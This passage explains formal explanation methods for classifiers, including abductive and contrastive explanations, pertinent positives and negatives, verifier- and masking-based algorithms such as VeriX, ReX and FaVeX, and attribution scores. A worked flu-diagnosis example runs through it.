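Only some changes to these features alter the decision. Half the maximum amount of sputum leaves the flu patient's margin at 0.75, and the class changes only when the amount reaches 0.8. In the dolphin example, {length} is a logical contrastive explanation because a length of 4 would change the answer, but a length of 3 would not. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) calls such sets "necessary reasons" and makes the same point, that at least one way of altering the set is certain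 to change the decision but others may not.

Papers use different names for the same kinds of explanation, so comparing papers requires checking their definitions first. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) notes that abductive explanations are also called "sufficient reasons" and "PI-explanations", and that logical contrastive explanations are also called "counterfactual explanations" or "necessary reasons".

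### Why the two kinds of sets always overlap

Each of the flu patient's abductive explanations shares at least one feature with each logical contrastive explanation:

| Abductive explanation | Shared with {sputum} | Shared with {fever} | Shared with {cough, chills} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, no sputum, no chills | sputum | fever | chills |
| Fever, no sputum, cough | sputum | fever | cough |

Every abductive explanation must contain at least one of cough and chills. If it contained neither, both would be free to vary, and changing them together can change the class, so the set would not guarantee the class.

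Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, building on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set on a list. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the logical contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so a complete list of one kind determines the other. For the flu patient, the minimal hitting sets of {sputum}, {fever} and {cough, chills} are {sputum, fever, cough} and {sputum, fever, chills}, which are the same two abductive explanations as before.

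So a feature that can change the class by itself appears in every abductive explanation. For the flu patient, these features are fever and sputum. PPs and PNs aren't connected in this way, and a full list of PPs doesn't determine the PNs.

Features that can change the class on their own are also useful for finding flaws. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish real MNIST digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, they found many single pixels that could change the decision, including some at the edge of the image. The generator often left a few grey pixels there, which real digits rarely have, and the classifier had learned to detect them. Edge pixels in a real digit are normally black, so changing one would presumably brighten it, making it a PN as well.

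The overlap is guaranteed only when the question is "Why this class and not any other?" With several classes and a chosen foil, changing a set of features may produce a different class but never the foil. Ignatiev and colleagues can still search for explanations aimed at a particular foil, but their theorem doesn't cover those explanations.

Geibinger and colleagues address the foil directly, following Lipton in comparing the cause of one outcome with the missing cause of the other. Their explanations have three parts: a reason for the actual class, a matching reason for the foil, and a shared background that both reasons rely on. They make the whole explanation as short as possible, then make the shared background as large as possible. One solution for the flu patient has cough and fever as the background, "no sputum" as the reason for "flu" and "sputum" as the reason for "not flu". A doctor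 could say that, with this cough and fever, it is flu because there is no sputum. Unlike CEM's explanation, this one guarantees the class "flu", because cough, fever and no sputum form an abductive explanation.

### What is necessary about a PN or a PP

Dhurandhar and colleagues define a PN as a factor whose absence is necessary for the classification. This is true if the rest of the input stays the same, but it is easy to overinterpret.

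A PN doesn't have to be the only addition that would change the class. The stricter flu classifier had two PNs, and losing the cough or the fever would also change the class, so the only abductive explanation contains all four features. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that the absences they report are "by no means a list" of everything that must be missing.

If a PN contains two features, as CEM's did with β = 0.1, the two must not appear together. Other members of the same class can have the features in a PN. For example, a patient whose only symptom is fever has a margin of 1, and adding chills lowers it to −0.5, so chills are a PN for that patient. But a patient with a cough, a fever and chills is still classified as having flu.

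Dhurandhar and colleagues make a stronger claim about PPs, writing that the PP for the handwritten 3 shows what is "necessary and sufficient" for that classification. In the original flu example, fever happens to meet both conditions, since the class changes without it. But suppose the constant is −0.5 instead of −1. Cough alone then gives a margin of 0.5 and fever alone gives 1.5, so each is a PP. The patient could lose either one and still be classified as having flu, so neither is necessary. Minimising the size of a PP does not test whether its features are necessary.

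An input often has many explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every abductive and logical contrastive explanation for thousands of decisions on six datasets, made by classifiers that combine many small decision trees. On German Credit, each decision had on average 59 abductive explanations and 67 logical contrastive ones. These averages suggest how much a single explanation can leave out, although they aren't counts of PPs and PNs.

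Kelly and Chockler (2025) test both conditions in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They call a set of pixels complete if the classifier outputs the same class when given only those pixels and a different class when only those pixels are masked. With the constant at −0.5, the flu patient's complete explanation is cough and fever together, because removing both brings the margin to −0.5.

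Kelly and Chockler also check the classifier's confidence. In one photo, a network recognises a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels is enough for the class "washbasin", but with a confidence of only 0.04, which can still be the highest score among a thousand classes. A complete explanation for the same photo has a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole image. When they mask those pixels, the class becomes "toilet seat".

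In tests on three networks and three collections of photos, sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average. Sets that were also necessary and gave the same confidence as the original image covered about 53%. A small pertinent positive can therefore leave out much of what supports the actual prediction.

### When more of the input changes the class

A set of pixels can be sufficient for a class even when a larger set that contains it is not. Kelly and Chockler show this with a photo that ResNet50, a standard image network, classifies as a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46. The network outputs the same class when everything except a small set of pixels is masked. Adding a few more pixels from the original photo changes the class to "eft", a young newt. (The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.)

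Even the flu classifier can behave like this. Take a patient with a cough, a fever and chills, whose margin is 0.5:

| Symptoms the classifier receives | Margin | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1 | flu |
| Fever, chills | −0.5 | not flu |
| Fever, chills, cough | 0.5 | flu |

Fever is a PP, but adding the patient's chills changes the class, and then adding the cough changes it back. Kelly and Chockler call a classifier monotonic if adding more of the input's features to a PP never changes the class. Marques-Silva uses "monotonic" for a different property, where the classes are ordered and raising a feature's value never lowers the class. For example, a better exam mark can't lead to a worse grade.

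Without monotonicity in Kelly and Chockler's sense, a sufficient set and a necessary one may share no features. For the patient with chills, fever alone is sufficient. But removing the cough from the complete input brings the margin to −0.5, so the cough is necessary. Someone who saw only the PP would probably conclude that the cough didn't matter.

Abductive explanations avoid this problem for every classifier. They guarantee the prediction for any values of the other features, including the true ones, so fixing more features can't change it. For the patient with chills, the only abductive explanation is {cough, fever, no sputum}.

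*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proposes a less demanding remedy. A set is "super-sufficient" if the prediction stays close to the original for that set and for every larger set containing it. If we apply this idea to classes, with zero as the base value, cough and fever together are super-sufficient for the patient with chills, but fever alone isn't. The condition would also exclude the ladybug pixels. It matters for PPs because people usually see them highlighted on the full image and assume that the rest of the image adds support.

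The same paper defines "necessary" unusually strictly. A set of features is necessary if the average prediction when only those features are unknown is close to the average when all features are unknown. Suppose each flu symptom is present half the time. The average margin is −1.5 when all symptoms are unknown and 1 when only the first patient's fever is unknown, so fever is not necessary in this sense, although removing it would change the class.

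### Small explanations or strong guarantees

The argument for abductive explanations is that a partial explanation can mislead. Marques-Silva objects that explanations without a formal guarantee can fit two different predictions, such as approving and rejecting a loan application, and considers them useless in practice. "Flu, because of the fever" has this fault, while "fever would be enough if every other symptom were absent" avoids it by including the condition. The objection is therefore strongest against PPs shown without their base values, which is probably how most users would see them.

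Bassan and colleagues consider strict sufficiency especially useful in safety-critical systems, where a single exception may be crucial. For example, testing one blank input is not enough for an engineer to determine whether other inputs can ever override a sensor reading.

The strong guarantee can make an abductive explanation large, because the explanation must hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. An explanation for a photo may have to include much of the image just to rule out pixel patterns that no camera would produce. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue against looking for rules that conclusively imply a class for a related reason, because a dataset may not have any such rules, whereas PPs and PNs almost always exist.

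But PPs also rely on unrealistic inputs. An abductive explanation must hold for a huge number of strange inputs, while a PP depends entirely on one. Bassan and colleagues note that a base value makes most sense when it has a clear meaning for the model, such as the placeholder that some language models learned to treat as a hidden word.

Excluding impossible inputs can shorten an abductive explanation without weakening it in practice. Suppose every patient with chills also has a cough. Fever and no sputum would then guarantee "flu", because the only combination that would change the prediction, chills without a cough, never occurs. Someone has to know which combinations are impossible, and a mistake would make the guarantee false.

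Another option is to let the other features move only a limited distance from their original values, which Bassan and colleagues call robust sufficiency. If each of the first patient's symptoms can change by at most 0.25, the margin can't fall below 0.25, so no feature has to stay fixed and the explanation is the empty set. This shows only that the decision is stable for small changes. At a limit of 0.4, the smallest explanation is "no sputum". At a limit of 1, the explanations are again the two abductive ones. The choice of limit affects the explanation as much as the choice of base value does.

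### Guarantees that hold most of the time

A guarantee can also allow some exceptions. A set of features is δ-sufficient if the class stays the same with probability at least δ when those features are fixed and the others vary at random. When δ = 1 and every combination of the other features can occur, this is the abductive condition.

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show that a sufficient explanation can be much smaller if it is allowed a tiny chance of failing. Their example is a classifier with 1,000 features, each 0 or 1. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, the others each have a weight of 1, and the total must reach 1,250. If every feature of the input is 1, guaranteeing the class requires fixing the first feature and 250 others. But if the other 999 features are random, about half of them will be 1, far more than the 250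 required, so fixing the first feature alone keeps the class with a probability of at least 0.999999.

The flu classifier is less extreme. If each symptom that isn't fixed is present half the time, independently of the rest, the probabilities for the first patient are:

| Fixed features | Probability of "flu" |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Fever | 38% |
| Fever, cough | 50% |
| Fever, no sputum | 75% |
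| Fever, no sputum, cough | 100% |
| Fever, no sputum, no chills | 100% |

The best pair is fever and no sputum, the same two facts as in CEM's contrastive explanation. This gives the PP and PN some support as a pair, although they keep the class with a probability of 75%, well short of a guarantee. The pair also does better than the two symptoms the patient has. In Subercaseaux and colleagues' example with five features, the best pair also combines a present feature with an absent one. It keeps the class with a probability of 7/8, compared with 5/8 for the best pair of present features.

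*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a matching notion for changes, in which a set of features is a δ-contrastive reason if letting only those features vary changes the prediction with a probability above δ. Under the same assumptions, varying sputum alone or fever alone changes the flu patient's class half the time. Varying cough and chills together changes it only a quarter of the time, because the cough must disappear and chills must appear. The logical definition treats all three sets alike, but a reader would probably want to know that the third is less likely to change the class.

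These probabilities depend on how the features vary. Real symptoms aren't independent, and few occur in half of all people. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, therefore train a model of the data and use it to fill in realistic values for the features left out of an explanation. They tested this on the Adult income data, reduced to 11 features. Explanations with a full guarantee needed 39% of the features on average. With 18%, or about two features, the class stayed the same with an average probability of 0.95.

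For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s, 10 pixels were enough for an average probability of about 0.99 across 50 test images. The 30-pixel explanations included white pixels from the digit and black pixels where the other digit would have been white. The black pixels serve as a pertinent negative, but they are in the same set as the positive evidence.

Wang and colleagues choose the features that give the highest average score, not the highest probability of keeping the class. The average is easier to compute, and it distinguishes a confident prediction from one that barely passes the threshold. It also sets a minimum for the probability:

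probability of keeping the class > (average score − threshold) / (highest possible score − threshold)

When the flu patient's fever and absence of sputum are held fixed, the average margin is 0.75, the highest is 2 and the threshold is 0. The formula therefore guarantees a probability above 37.5%. The true probability is 75%, so the bound is correct but conservative.

Probabilistic explanations seem the best compromise for most readers, if they include the probability and a description of the data behind it. A statement like "95% of applicants with these features were also rejected" is easy to understand. Such a statement is not enough where one exception could do serious harm, and it doesn't show what would happen if someone deliberately changed a feature.

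### When features affect one another

Beckers (2022) illustrates this last problem in *Causal Explanations and XAI* with a bank that approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Customers with more than 1,000,000 in savings also rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so in realistic data the box is sufficient for approval with probability 1. But advising an applicant to rent a box would be absurd, because the box doesn't cause the approval. The box alone wouldn't qualify as an abductive explanation, which must also hold for people who have a box and no savings.

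Beckers distinguishes three grades of causal sufficiency. Suppose savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income. An applicant with a deposit of 25,000 and an income of 50,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan.

- **Weak sufficiency:** the income and deposit are enough as long as nobody interferes with anything else.
- **Direct sufficiency:** the chosen values are enough whatever happens to the other features. Savings of 45,001 meet this condition at any income, but the applicant's income and deposit do not.
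- **Strong sufficiency:** the chosen values are enough as long as certain named features are left alone. The income and deposit are enough if the applicant doesn't touch the savings.

An applicant who hears only that their income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of their savings and then be refused. Beckers therefore recommends strong sufficiency, which includes a warning against this. A pertinent positive needs a similar warning about its base values.

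Beckers proves that if no feature influences another, all three grades are equivalent and match the condition for an abductive explanation. A PP is weaker than any of them, because it tests only one setting of the other features. In most real datasets, however, some features do influence others. For example, fever and chills often occur together, and savings usually depend on income.

The same issue affects PNs, because everything outside the PN is assumed to stay the same. Another applicant earns 75,000, has 25,000 in savings and is refused. With savings held constant, the income would have to rise to just over 100,000. But a higher income also increases savings under Beckers's assumptions, so just over 85,000 would be enough. A PN based on income alone would overstate the missing income by 15,000.

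## Finding minimal feature sets by masking and by proof

CEM's gradient search can return part of a feature, such as 0.41 fever. Two other types of methods include or leave out each feature as a whole. Masking methods hide parts of the input and check which class the classifier assigns to the rest. Proof-based methods use a program called a verifier to check whether any permitted change to the features outside the explanation could alter the class.

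### How ReX ranks pixels

Kelly and Chockler built their complete explanations with ReX, an open-source masking tool for images. ReX divides an image into a few large patches, hides different combinations of them and records which combinations leave the predicted class unchanged. It then divides the patches that mattered into smaller ones and repeats the process. The result depends on where the first divisions fall, so ReX starts again several times with new random divisions (20 times in Kelly and Chockler's experiments) and combines the results into one map.

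The map ranks pixels by responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation. A feature's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features that must be hidden first for hiding this one to change the class. Hiding the flu patient's fever changes the class immediately, so fever has a responsibility of 1. The cough has a responsibility of 0, because hiding it never changes the class, whatever else is hidden. If the constant in the flu classifier is −0.5 instead of −1, either symptom alone is enough. Hiding the cough then changes the class only if the fever is hidden too, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

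### From a ranking to a set of pixels

Kelly and Chockler use the ranking to build two images. One starts fully masked and the other intact, and each pixel restored to the first, in order of responsibility, is masked in the second. Once the first image gets the original class, the restored pixels are sufficient. Once the second image has also lost that class, the pixels restored by then are necessary too, and the set is complete. With the constant at −0.5, restoring the fever is sufficient, but the other input still has a cough and is still classified as "flu". The set is complete only after the cough has also been restored to the first input and masked in the second.

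A sufficient set of this kind is a PP with the masking colour as its base value, so it can also be empty. A non-empty set is a smallest restoration that changes the blank image's class to the original one, much as a PN is a smallest addition that changes the original image's class to another.

The user can also set a minimum confidence, as a share of the classifier's confidence in the whole image. If the confidence for the complete set differs from the original, a second procedure adds "adjustment pixels" until the two agree to four decimal places. It adds the most responsible of the remaining pixels to raise the confidence and the least responsible to lower it. In the washbasin photo, the network's confidence was higher for the complete set than for the whole photo. Once adjustment pixels had removed the difference, the set covered 82% of the image. These pixels lowered the network's confidence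 even though it classified them, on their own, as a washbasin.

### Results on photographs

Kelly and Chockler tested three standard networks (ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin_t) on the PascalVOC photo collection, about 4,000 photos from ImageNet, and ECSSD, which contains more complex scenes. On a data-centre GPU, computing all the sets took about 6 seconds per image for ResNet50 and MobileNet and about 16 seconds for Swin_t.

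The average sufficient set contained 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image. ResNet50 generally needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and complete sets.

These sizes depend on the ranking as well as the classifier, because the procedure never removes a pixel it has added. When Kelly and Chockler replaced ReX's ranking with one from LIME, the average sufficient set grew to 14% of the image. With Grad-CAM, another attribution method, it was about 5% for ResNet50 but about 61% for Swin_t. So a large sufficient set may only mean that the ranking put some useless pixels near the top. The ranking mattered much less for the sets that matched the original confidence, which covered between 53% and 59% of the image with all three methods.

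Masking a complete set also shows which class the rest of the photo supports. In one photo of a colobus monkey, ResNet50's complete set includes the muzzle, and masking the set changes the class to "guenon", another monkey. This suggests an answer to "why colobus rather than guenon?", although a PN would reach the foil by adding features rather than removing them. The new class isn't always so sensible. MobileNet misclassifies one photo as an ox, and masking the complete set changes the class to "moped".

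### What the equivalence proof covers

Kelly and Chockler prove that a sufficient set is equivalent to an abductive explanation, but only if the set keeps the classifier's output the same for every combination of values that the other features can take. Masking those features with a single colour tests just one combination.

Their algorithm is designed for an intermediate case, partial maskings of the photo, in which each pixel outside the set has either its original value or the masking value (zero in the experiments). A photo of about 50,000 pixels has far too many partial maskings to test, so the algorithm tests only the images produced as it adds and removes pixels in order. The equivalence therefore doesn't apply to the sets in the experiments. A set that passes could still fail when a few more pixels become visible, as happened with the ladybug.

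Kelly and Chockler also prove that deciding whether a set exactly meets their definitions is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every classifier. This is a good reason to settle for an approximation.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Proof-based methods usually begin with every feature fixed at its original value, which guarantees the class. They then free the features one by one. After each step, a verifier either proves that no combination of values for the free features changes the class, or finds one that does. If it finds one, the method fixes the feature just freed and adds it to the explanation; otherwise the feature stays free.

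For the original flu patient, with a cough and a fever, the loop runs as follows if each symptom can take any value from 0 to 1:

| Feature tested | Free during the check | Lowest possible margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | cough | 1 | stays free |
| Fever | cough, fever | −1 | kept |
| Sputum | cough, sputum | −1.5 | kept |
| Chills | cough, chills | −0.5 | kept |

The result is {fever, no sputum, no chills}, one of the patient's two abductive explanations. A single pass is enough, because a feature that cannot be freed at one step cannot be freed later, when more features are free. If the loop tests chills first, it frees chills and must keep cough, giving the other explanation, {fever, no sputum, cough}.

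### Why the order matters

Both explanations have three features, but the order in which the loop tests features can also affect the size. Suppose the constant is 0, so the patient's margin is 3. If the loop starts with sputum, it can free that feature, because full sputum still leaves a margin of 0.5. It can't free anything else, so the explanation is {cough, fever, no chills}. If the loop starts with cough and then tests chills, it can free both, and the explanation is {fever, no sputum}. Both sets are minimal, since neither can lose a feature and still guarantee the class, but only the second is the smallest.

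In this example, freeing the least influential features first gives a smaller set. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the same idea to images. It changes each pixel on its own, measures the effect on the network's confidence, and tests the pixels in order from the smallest effect to the largest. Explanations for handwritten digits contained 181 pixels on average with this order, compared with 294 with a random order. The reduction was smaller for traffic signs, from 384 pixels to 357.

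Such rankings are only a guide, because the effect of changing one pixel may depend on others. Guaranteeing the smallest explanation may require a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) describe a shortcut that often works better in practice, which is to collect the logical contrastive explanations and then compute their smallest hitting set.

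### What a failed check reveals

A failed check produces a counterexample, an input that differs from the original only in the free features and is classified differently. In the last check for the flu patient, the counterexample is a patient with a fever and chills but no cough, whose margin is −0.5. The changed features, cough and chills, are a logical contrastive explanation.

Some counterexamples change more features than they need to. In the fever check, the verifier might return a patient with neither a cough nor a fever. Restoring the cough still leaves the class at "not flu", so the logical contrastive explanation is {fever}. This explanation has to include the feature under test, because the verifier has already proved that the features freed earlier can't change the class by themselves. Here the three failed checks lead to all three logical contrastive explanations, but a larger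 classifier usually has many more than one pass can find.

Wu and colleagues get a counterexample for every pixel in an explanation without extra computation. Their explanation for a handwritten 1 includes background pixels that rule out an 8, a 5 and a 2. In their example of a handwritten 2, black pixels on the left and in the middle matter because white pixels there might make it a 0 or a 3. Background pixels like these play the same role as a PN, and different pixels can rule out different foils.

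### Keeping changes small

The flu example let every symptom take any value. Most proof-based methods for images let each free pixel's brightness change by at most a small amount, ε (epsilon). This is the robust sufficiency described earlier. The limit keeps explanations smaller, because they no longer have to account for unrealistic images, and makes verification easier.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a handwritten 0, the explanation is empty when ε is 1%. As ε grows, more pixels have to stay fixed. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the largest change it tolerates, so that a reader can see how the explanation depends on ε.

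Their main experiments used 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. At 5%, a black pixel can become only a very dark grey. The short white stroke that turns a 3 into a 5 is far outside this range, so the proof doesn't cover it. Each counterexample can combine tiny changes to hundreds of pixels, so the counterexamples resemble the faint haze of an adversarial attack more than a missing stroke.

### Why verification is slow

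Most of the difficulty comes from the network's ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The verifier first calculates the range of numbers each ReLU could receive. If the range is entirely positive, the unit always passes its input on, and if it is entirely negative, the unit always outputs zero. Otherwise, the verifier may have to consider positive and negative inputs separately, and n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

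In practice, users set a time limit for each check, and the usual loop keeps the feature if time runs out. The explanation still guarantees the class but may contain unnecessary pixels. Wu and colleagues tried a faster verifier that calculates bounds without splitting the problem into cases. With it, the average time per digit fell from 175 to 106 seconds, but the explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

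Marques-Silva argues that problems that are hard in theory are often manageable in practice, and points to logic solvers that routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Neural networks have so far been harder to handle. *VeriX* took about three minutes for an image of a digit with only 784 pixels, and 14 minutes for an image of a traffic sign with only 1,024.

### Faster proofs

The simplest way to save time is to test many features in one check. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which tries to free a large group of pixels together and splits the group in half if the check fails. This binary search produces the same explanation as testing the pixels one at a time, but with fewer checks. Another search in the same paper finds smaller explanations but takes longer.

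Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, shrink the network instead. They merge units that behave alike and calculate how large the resulting error could be, so any feature set sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, they try the counterexample on the original network. If it changes the class there too, the feature stays in the explanation; otherwise, they undo some of the merging and check again. This reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the explanations contained 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the ordinary loop.

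It isn't safe to test each pixel separately and then free all those that pass. The flu patient's cough and chills each pass alone, but freeing both can change the class. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating the most that each pixel could take off the margin and adding up these amounts for a whole batch. For cough and chills, the total is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is more than the patient's margin of 2, so only one of them can be free.

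FAME also avoids the need for a fixed order. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. They compared FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks:

| Images and network | Pixels, VeriX+ | Pixels, FAME | Seconds, VeriX+ | Seconds, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 225 | 13.9 | 8.8 |
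| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 122 | 56.7 | 5.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 333 | 56.2 | 5.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185.0 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster every time. Its explanations were larger for the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that they are consistently smaller. The explanations guarantee the class, but because FAME relies on approximate bounds, they may include pixels that an exact verifier could show to be unnecessary. The networks are also very simple. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each, and the one for traffic signs is wrong about 14% of the time.

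### The largest networks so far

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested much larger networks with their algorithm, FaVeX. It starts with a binary search and switches to checking features one at a time when the search stops finding groups it can free. It also reuses work from earlier checks, such as starting from the last check's counterexample, because successive checks usually differ by a single free feature. On networks with 20 to 100 ReLUs, FaVeX was up to 16 times faster than binary search alone.

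The table shows the average results for handwritten digits. ε is a fraction of the full brightness range.

| ReLUs in the network | ε | Images tested | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The largest network has about 17 million parameters and state-of-the-art results among networks trained to resist small changes. This training also makes networks easier to verify. But the largest network's explanations cover an average of 58% of the image, based on only three digits. For three small colour photos, the explanations contained 733 pixels and took almost two hours each.

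The results for the two larger networks depend on a new way of handling timeouts. With the ordinary loop and a limit of 60 seconds per check, De Palma and colleagues found no counterexamples for these networks, so every pixel in the explanation was there because its check had timed out. FaVeX instead puts undecided pixels in a separate group and lets them keep varying in later checks. This gives the verifier more ways to change the class, so it finds counterexamples more easily. For the largest network, FaVeX found them for 207 of the 457 pixels in an average digit explanation, in less than a third of the time.

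De Palma and colleagues treat those 207 pixels as the more important part of the explanation, and in one example the pixels form a recognisable change to the digit. But the guarantee requires all 457 pixels to stay fixed. A counterexample may depend on changes to the undecided pixels, so it doesn't prove that the tested pixel is still needed when they are fixed.

### Networks designed for explanation

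Another approach is to choose a classifier that is easier to explain. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs, much as the flu classifier adds up four terms. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure so that the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and each check involves a much smaller network. However, a purely additive model can't represent a symptom that matters only in combination with another. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies provable explanations for additive models that include such combinations.

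A network can also learn to produce its own explanations. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, the network outputs a class and a score for each feature, and the features with scores above a threshold form the explanation. During training, a second pass keeps these features and changes the others. The training rewards correct predictions, explanations that preserve the prediction in the second pass, and small explanations. Without the last reward, the network could select the whole input, which is always sufficient. Once trained, the network needs little computation to produce explanations, but training only makes them likely to be sufficient. A guarantee would require a verifier, and the method cannot explain an existing classifier.

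### Choosing a method

| Family | What the result guarantees | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (CEM) | the class for the one input it returns | up to 9,000 steps per search | gradients |
| Masking (ReX) | the class for the masked images it tested | about 6 to 16 seconds per photo | outputs only |
| Proof (FaVeX, FAME) | the class for every input within ε | seconds to hours per small image | the whole network, usually with ReLUs |

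A proof gives a broader guarantee than masking, but a set that passes the proof can still fail as a PP, because masking moves features much further than ε. With ε = 0.25, for example, the flu patient's explanation was empty, yet masking all the symptoms produces "not flu". A set can also be a PP but fail the proof, as fever alone does when the other symptoms can take any value.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues used the verifier to measure how often feature sets from two methods that don't use proofs, Anchors and SIS, are sufficient. Anchors tests random changes to the features outside the set, and SIS looks for small sets that keep the prediction when the rest is masked. At most 25% of either method's explanations were provably sufficient, and for small colour photos the figures were 3% and 0%. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but SIS took 323 seconds per digit, compared with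 122 for the proof-based method.

Masking is the only practical choice for a large photo classifier, or for one that users can only query. Proof makes sense for a small network in a safety-critical system, if an engineer can say how large a change to expect. Someone with access to a small enough network can also use the verifier to check a set found by masking. This takes one check, whereas building a minimal explanation can take hundreds.

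## Comparison with attribution scores

Gradient search, masking and proof all return a set of features. The most popular explanation tools return a number for every feature instead. Four kinds of score matter here:

- **LIME** changes the input slightly many times, records the classifier's output each time and fits a linear model to the results, with more weight on the changes closest to the original. The coefficients of that model are the scores.
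- **Shapley values** come from game theory. If the features join the input one at a time, each changes the output by some amount when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average amount over all possible orders. A program called SHAP estimates these averages.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from a network's score for a class and divides it among the units in the layer below according to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share.
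- **Grad-CAM** is for networks that process images. It uses gradients to find which patterns in a late layer raise the class score most, then marks where they occur as a coarse heat map.

### Scores for the flu patient

In a linear classifier, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. For the patient with a cough and a fever, the contributions are fever 2, cough 1, sputum 0 and chills 0. Shapley values that start from a patient with no symptoms are the same, because each symptom changes the margin by the same amount regardless of the order in which symptoms are added. Sputum and chills both score zero, even though adding sputum would change the diagnosis and adding chills would not.

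Other scoring methods give sputum a nonzero score. If LIME fits its linear model to the margin, it recovers the weights, and sputum has the largest weight. Another method compares the patient with an average patient. If half of all patients have each symptom, a symptom's score is its weight times the difference between its value and 0.5.

| Symptom | Value | Weight | Weight × value | Compared with the average patient |
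|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fever | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sputum | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Chills | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

In the last column, the absence of sputum is the strongest evidence for flu. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a similar example with four yes-or-no features. The input values are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and their Shapley values are −0.13, −0.33, 0.08 and 0. The two absent features therefore have the largest absolute scores. So the complaint that attribution methods ignore what is missing is fair only when the baseline is zero or the method can mask only what is present.

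However, neither of the other two columns identifies the PN. Chills have a sizeable weight, and their absence has a higher score than the presence of the cough, but adding chills alone wouldn't change this patient's class. To see that, a reader also needs to know that the margin is 2, which is more than chills would remove and less than sputum would remove.

### Negative scores and pertinent negatives

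A feature with a negative score is easy to confuse with a pertinent negative (PN). Take the patient with a cough, a fever and chills, whose margin is 0.5. Weight times value gives the chills a score of −1.5, so they count against flu, but the classifier still outputs "flu". Removing them would increase the margin. The PN is still sputum, which this patient doesn't have and which would change the class if it were present.

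In their 2018 paper, Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish PNs from negatively scored features. They argue that someone who asks why an input belongs to a class wants the evidence for that class, which includes the absence of a PN. A negatively scored feature is evidence against the class. In one of their digit examples, LRP gives negative relevance to a small curve at the upper left of a 4. That curve is present in the image and makes the digit look less like a 4, whereas the PN is the missing line that would turn the 4 into a 9.

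They consider evidence against the class to be of secondary importance, which seems to understate how much it matters. The contrastive explanation is "fever is present and sputum is absent" for both the patient with chills and the patient without, although the chills cut the margin from 2 to 0.5. A doctor would want to know about the effect of the chills, and only the attribution scores include it.

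### When a PP is a cut-off on the scores

For linear classifiers, PPs and scores are almost the same thing. Artelt and Hammer's exact method for PPs, which ranks features by contribution and adds them from the top, shows why. Let w be the weights, b the constant and y the original class, written as 1 or −1. If the classifier receives only the features in a set S, with everything else at zero, the class stays the same when

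y × b + Σ zᵢ > 0, summed over the features i in S, where zᵢ = y × wᵢ × x₀ᵢ

Each zᵢ is the feature's attribution score for the predicted class, which is its weight times its value, with the sign reversed if that class is −1. No k scores have a higher total than the k largest, so if adding those to the constant doesn't give a positive sum, no other set of k features will. Adding features from the highest score down until the sum is positive therefore gives a smallest PP.

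There may be more than one smallest PP. With a constant of −0.5, fever and cough were each enough alone, but the ranking gives only fever. Artelt and Hammer also warn that there may be no solution, but one always exists if y is the class the classifier predicted, because keeping every feature then works.

The same reasoning gives PNs when every feature is either present or absent. We list how much each absent symptom would reduce the margin (2.5 for sputum, 1.5 for chills) and go down the list until the total reaches 2. Sputum alone is enough. This method requires the contributions that absent features would make if they were present, which scores computed as weight times value don't include.

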